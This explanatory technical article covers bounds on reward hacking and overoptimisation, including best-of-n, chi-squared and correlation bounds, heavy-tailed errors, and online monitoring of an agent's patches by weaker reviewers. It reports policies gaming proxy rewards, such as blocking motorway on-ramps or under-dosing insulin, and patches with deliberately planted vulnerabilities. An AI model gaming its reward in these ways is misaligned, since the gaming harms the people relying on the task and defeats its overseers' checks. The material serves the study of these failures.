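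With best-of-n, a developer knows C in advance, but training has no such limit. If training makes every word of a 200-word answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A developer can calculate the ratio for any sampled answer, because a language model assigns a probability to each one, but an answer outside the sample may have a larger ratio. In the earlier example, where the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain phrase, training raised the share of wrongly accepted answers from 1.6% to 54%, a factor of 34.

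Sriraman and Block apply the same reasoning to comparisons, since reward scores have no natural unit. They count how often the reward model misranks a pair of the original model's answers, which a developer can measure with ordinary preference labels. By the reward model's ranking, the best of 16 drafts beats a new random draft 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. If the reward model misranks 2% of pairs, the true rate can be at most 32 points lower (16 × 2), so the best draft is actually better at least 62% of the time.

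Current reward models are rarely accurate enough for this bound to help. Once the error rate passes about 8%, the bound no longer guarantees that best-of-n beats a single draft, whatever n is. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models that misranked 34% to 41% of pairs of the original model's answers. Best-of-n may still work well with such models, but this bound can't prove that it does.

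A small change to best-of-n stops the limit on the loss from growing with the number of drafts. For example, the developer generates 1,000 drafts and picks one at random from the top 63, so that no answer becomes much more than 16 times as likely as before. Sriraman and Block prove that extra drafts do no harm under this method. But the developer still has to choose what fraction of the drafts to pick from, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method.

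### Root-mean-square error

Another bound replaces the largest probability ratio with an average one:

average error on new outputs ≤ root-mean-square error on original outputs × √(1 + χ²)

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. To calculate 1 + χ², the developer takes outputs from the new distribution, divides each one's new probability by its old probability, and averages the results.

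For best-of-n without ties, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or 8.3 for 16 drafts, and its square root is 2.9. If the errors follow a bell curve and average 0.02 in size, their root-mean-square is 0.025 and the limit is 0.07, much tighter than 0.32. In the example with 2% worthless answers, the root-mean-square error is 0.14 and the limit is 0.41, which is looser. This version of the limit helps when errors are spread fairly evenly.

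To turn a limit on the error into a limit on the loss, the developer adds the expected error on the answers that an ideal choice would have produced. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no method of choosing can keep the loss from depending on probability ratios. Every method has cases where its loss relative to a better policy is at least a quarter of the root-mean-square error times the square root of that policy's average ratio. With an error of 0.1 and an average ratio of 25, the loss in such a case is at least 0.125.

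They also prove that the loss from best-of-n can grow roughly in proportion to √n, no matter how small the error on the original outputs is. So a low error on a test set doesn't guarantee a low loss once a developer optimises hard enough.

Their own method sets a score threshold and picks among the answers above it, each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and a moderate setting, it would pick the first answer 54% of the time, the second 42%, the third 4% and the fourth never. In an experiment on grade-school maths, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while this method's accuracy levelled off. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in practice.

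A developer can estimate the root-mean-square error from labels and χ² from the two models' probabilities, but rare cases can make both estimates too low. Suppose a reward model with no upper limit on its scores overrates one answer in 10,000 by 10 points and makes no other errors. The true root-mean-square error is 0.1, but a sample of 300 labeled answers has a 97% chance of including none of the overrated ones, which would make the estimate zero.

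### Correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation r between the score and the true reward, measured on what the original policy does. They define reward hacking as optimising the score and ending up with less true reward than the original policy had. With both gains in standard deviations, their bound is:

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The proof splits the standardised score into r times the true reward plus a remainder. On the original outputs, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Any further gain in score must come from an increase in the true reward.

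If scores follow a bell curve, choosing the best of 16 samples raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, and √χ² is 2.7. At a correlation of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.66. At a correlation of 0.71, which corresponds to a reliability ratio of 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 0.2, although the true gain would be 1.2 if the noise were independent and also followed a bell curve. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above about 0.76.

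The developer can estimate r by labelling a sample of the original policy's behaviour. The bound also requires that the new policy does only things the original policy sometimes did. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved, but training may be unable to raise it above zero.

The bound suggests penalising √χ² during training instead of the usual KL divergence, with a stronger penalty when r is low. If an output has become 1,000 times as likely, the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is 6.9, while the χ² penalty depends on the ratio itself.

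For agents, the divergence has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy rewarded for saving money on insulin gave slightly less insulin at each step. Its choices stayed close to the original policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

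| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

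Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the original. In the traffic task, the score was average speed, and the policy learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could drive faster. The χ² penalty did much better than the KL penalty on the insulin and tomato tasks. It did hardly better on chatbot answers, where it makes no difference whether the penalty covers situations, and where a larger reward model was used in place of the true reward. For each method, all these results use the penalty strength that achieved the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a 2026 follow-up, builds on the same definition.

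### Heavy-tailed errors

A bound based on squared errors is useless if the average squared error is infinite, which can happen when errors have a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth 0. Each score is the answer's worth plus an independent error, and the developer picks at random among answers that score above a cutoff. The table compares bell-curve errors that have a standard deviation of 1 with heavy-tailed errors that exceed any value x above 1 with probability 1/x²:

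| Cutoff | Good answers among those above it, bell-curve errors | Good answers among those above it, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 55% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 50.5% |

A good answer can reach the same score as a bad one with an error one point smaller. If errors follow a bell curve, the smaller error is far more likely. With a heavy tail, however, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score gives almost no information about quality.

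Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average true value back to where it was without selection. If independent errors have a tail as light as a bell curve's, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising.

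They prove a similar pair of results for training with a KL penalty. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero. If the errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed, true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, again assuming that true value has no ceiling.

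With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, a policy can raise its average score with little KL penalty. If it raises the share of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100, the score rises by about 20 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half that of choosing the better of two answers. If it instead raises the share with errors above 100,000 from one in 10 billion to one in 10,000, the score rises by the same amount and the KL divergence is only 0.0013. Nearly all the answers stay the same in both cases, so true quality hardly changes. The χ² divergence is about 100 in both, compared with 7.3 for best-of-16, so a χ² penalty would be much harder to avoid.

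The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow during ordinary training, which might allow true quality to rise. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value. Limiting the range of the reward prevents this particular failure, but the keyword experiments still ended in collapse even though a verifier's rewards are already limited to 0 and 1.

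A developer can examine the tail of the scores without any gold labels. Kwa and colleagues did this for two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores did the same on random text, but Starling's results on 30,000 random texts were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is about the same as the divergence from choosing the best of 1.7 million answers.

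This is fairly good evidence that heavy tails were not a practical problem for those two models. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and a sample of 16,000 can't show what happens to one answer in a million.

### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say this is probably false for reward models. They give a counterexample in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For answers worth between −1 and 1, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other answers perfectly.

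Mediocre answers scoring above 4 outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1, because error can lift a mediocre answer to that score, while an excellent answer reaches it only if its true value is 4. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true value as the cutoff rises. The limit should be 1, because answers with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the cutoff, but selection stops helping in either case.

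Dependence between errors and true quality may also explain why true quality eventually fell in the overoptimisation curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the answers with the largest errors also had features that made them worse. A developer can test for dependence by labelling answers from across the range of scores and checking whether the errors vary with true quality, but the extreme answers that matter most will be the hardest to find.

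### Learning from mistakes as they happen

A developer who finds out soon after each action whether it did harm can do without any limit on the overseers' errors. Overman and Bayati start with a low λ and adjust it after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, α is the share of harmful actions the developer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. The harmful share provably stays below α plus an allowance that shrinks as the agent takes more actions. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.3, and the agent always chooses the default once λ reaches 3, the allowance is 11 harmful actions in total, or 3.7 percentage points over 300 actions. The proof covers any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires the default to be harmless and every alternative to have some penalty.

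The test used 300 software tasks. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches per task. The patch it spent the least effort on was the safe default, and the one it spent the most effort on had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate vulnerability. Ten reviewers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after reading four random files from the project.

| Policy | Vulnerable patches accepted | Tasks solved |
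|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but this is weak evidence that the reviewers were good, because λ adjusts to compensate for poor ones. The share of tasks solved is a better test of the reviewers. A developer who used the most-effort patch on a random 9% of tasks and the default on the rest would also accept 5% vulnerable patches, and would solve about 13.5% of tasks. The ten reviewers therefore added less than 1 percentage point to the share solved.

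Proving the limit requires measuring the loss itself. The researchers knew the loss because they had planted the vulnerabilities, but a developer would often have to rely on another fallible judge. Random errors in the reported losses average out, but consistent ones do not. If the judge misses harm in 5% of actions, the true rate of harm could stay up to 5 percentage points above the target. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes.

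### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is ideal for best-of-n, but training with it can still be slow. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the model being trained is likely to write. The minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one that gives a high score to one good answer.

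They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with their five reward models, putting all scores on the same overall scale. They compared these with a reward model treated as the truth, and with a version of it that kept every ranking but shrank the differences between scores. This compressed version was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imperfect models. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did.

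After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of reward models, which included one built to be accurate but to give nearly equal scores to different answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first few passes, training with one imperfect reward model worked better than training with the true reward, but with longer training, the true reward it achieved levelled off sooner and could fall.

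A developer can measure this variance without gold labels by scoring several answers to each prompt. The answers have to come from the model that will be trained, because the same reward model can separate one model's answers well and another's poorly. The reward model also has to be accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that reward model's own score the most for every model tested, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.
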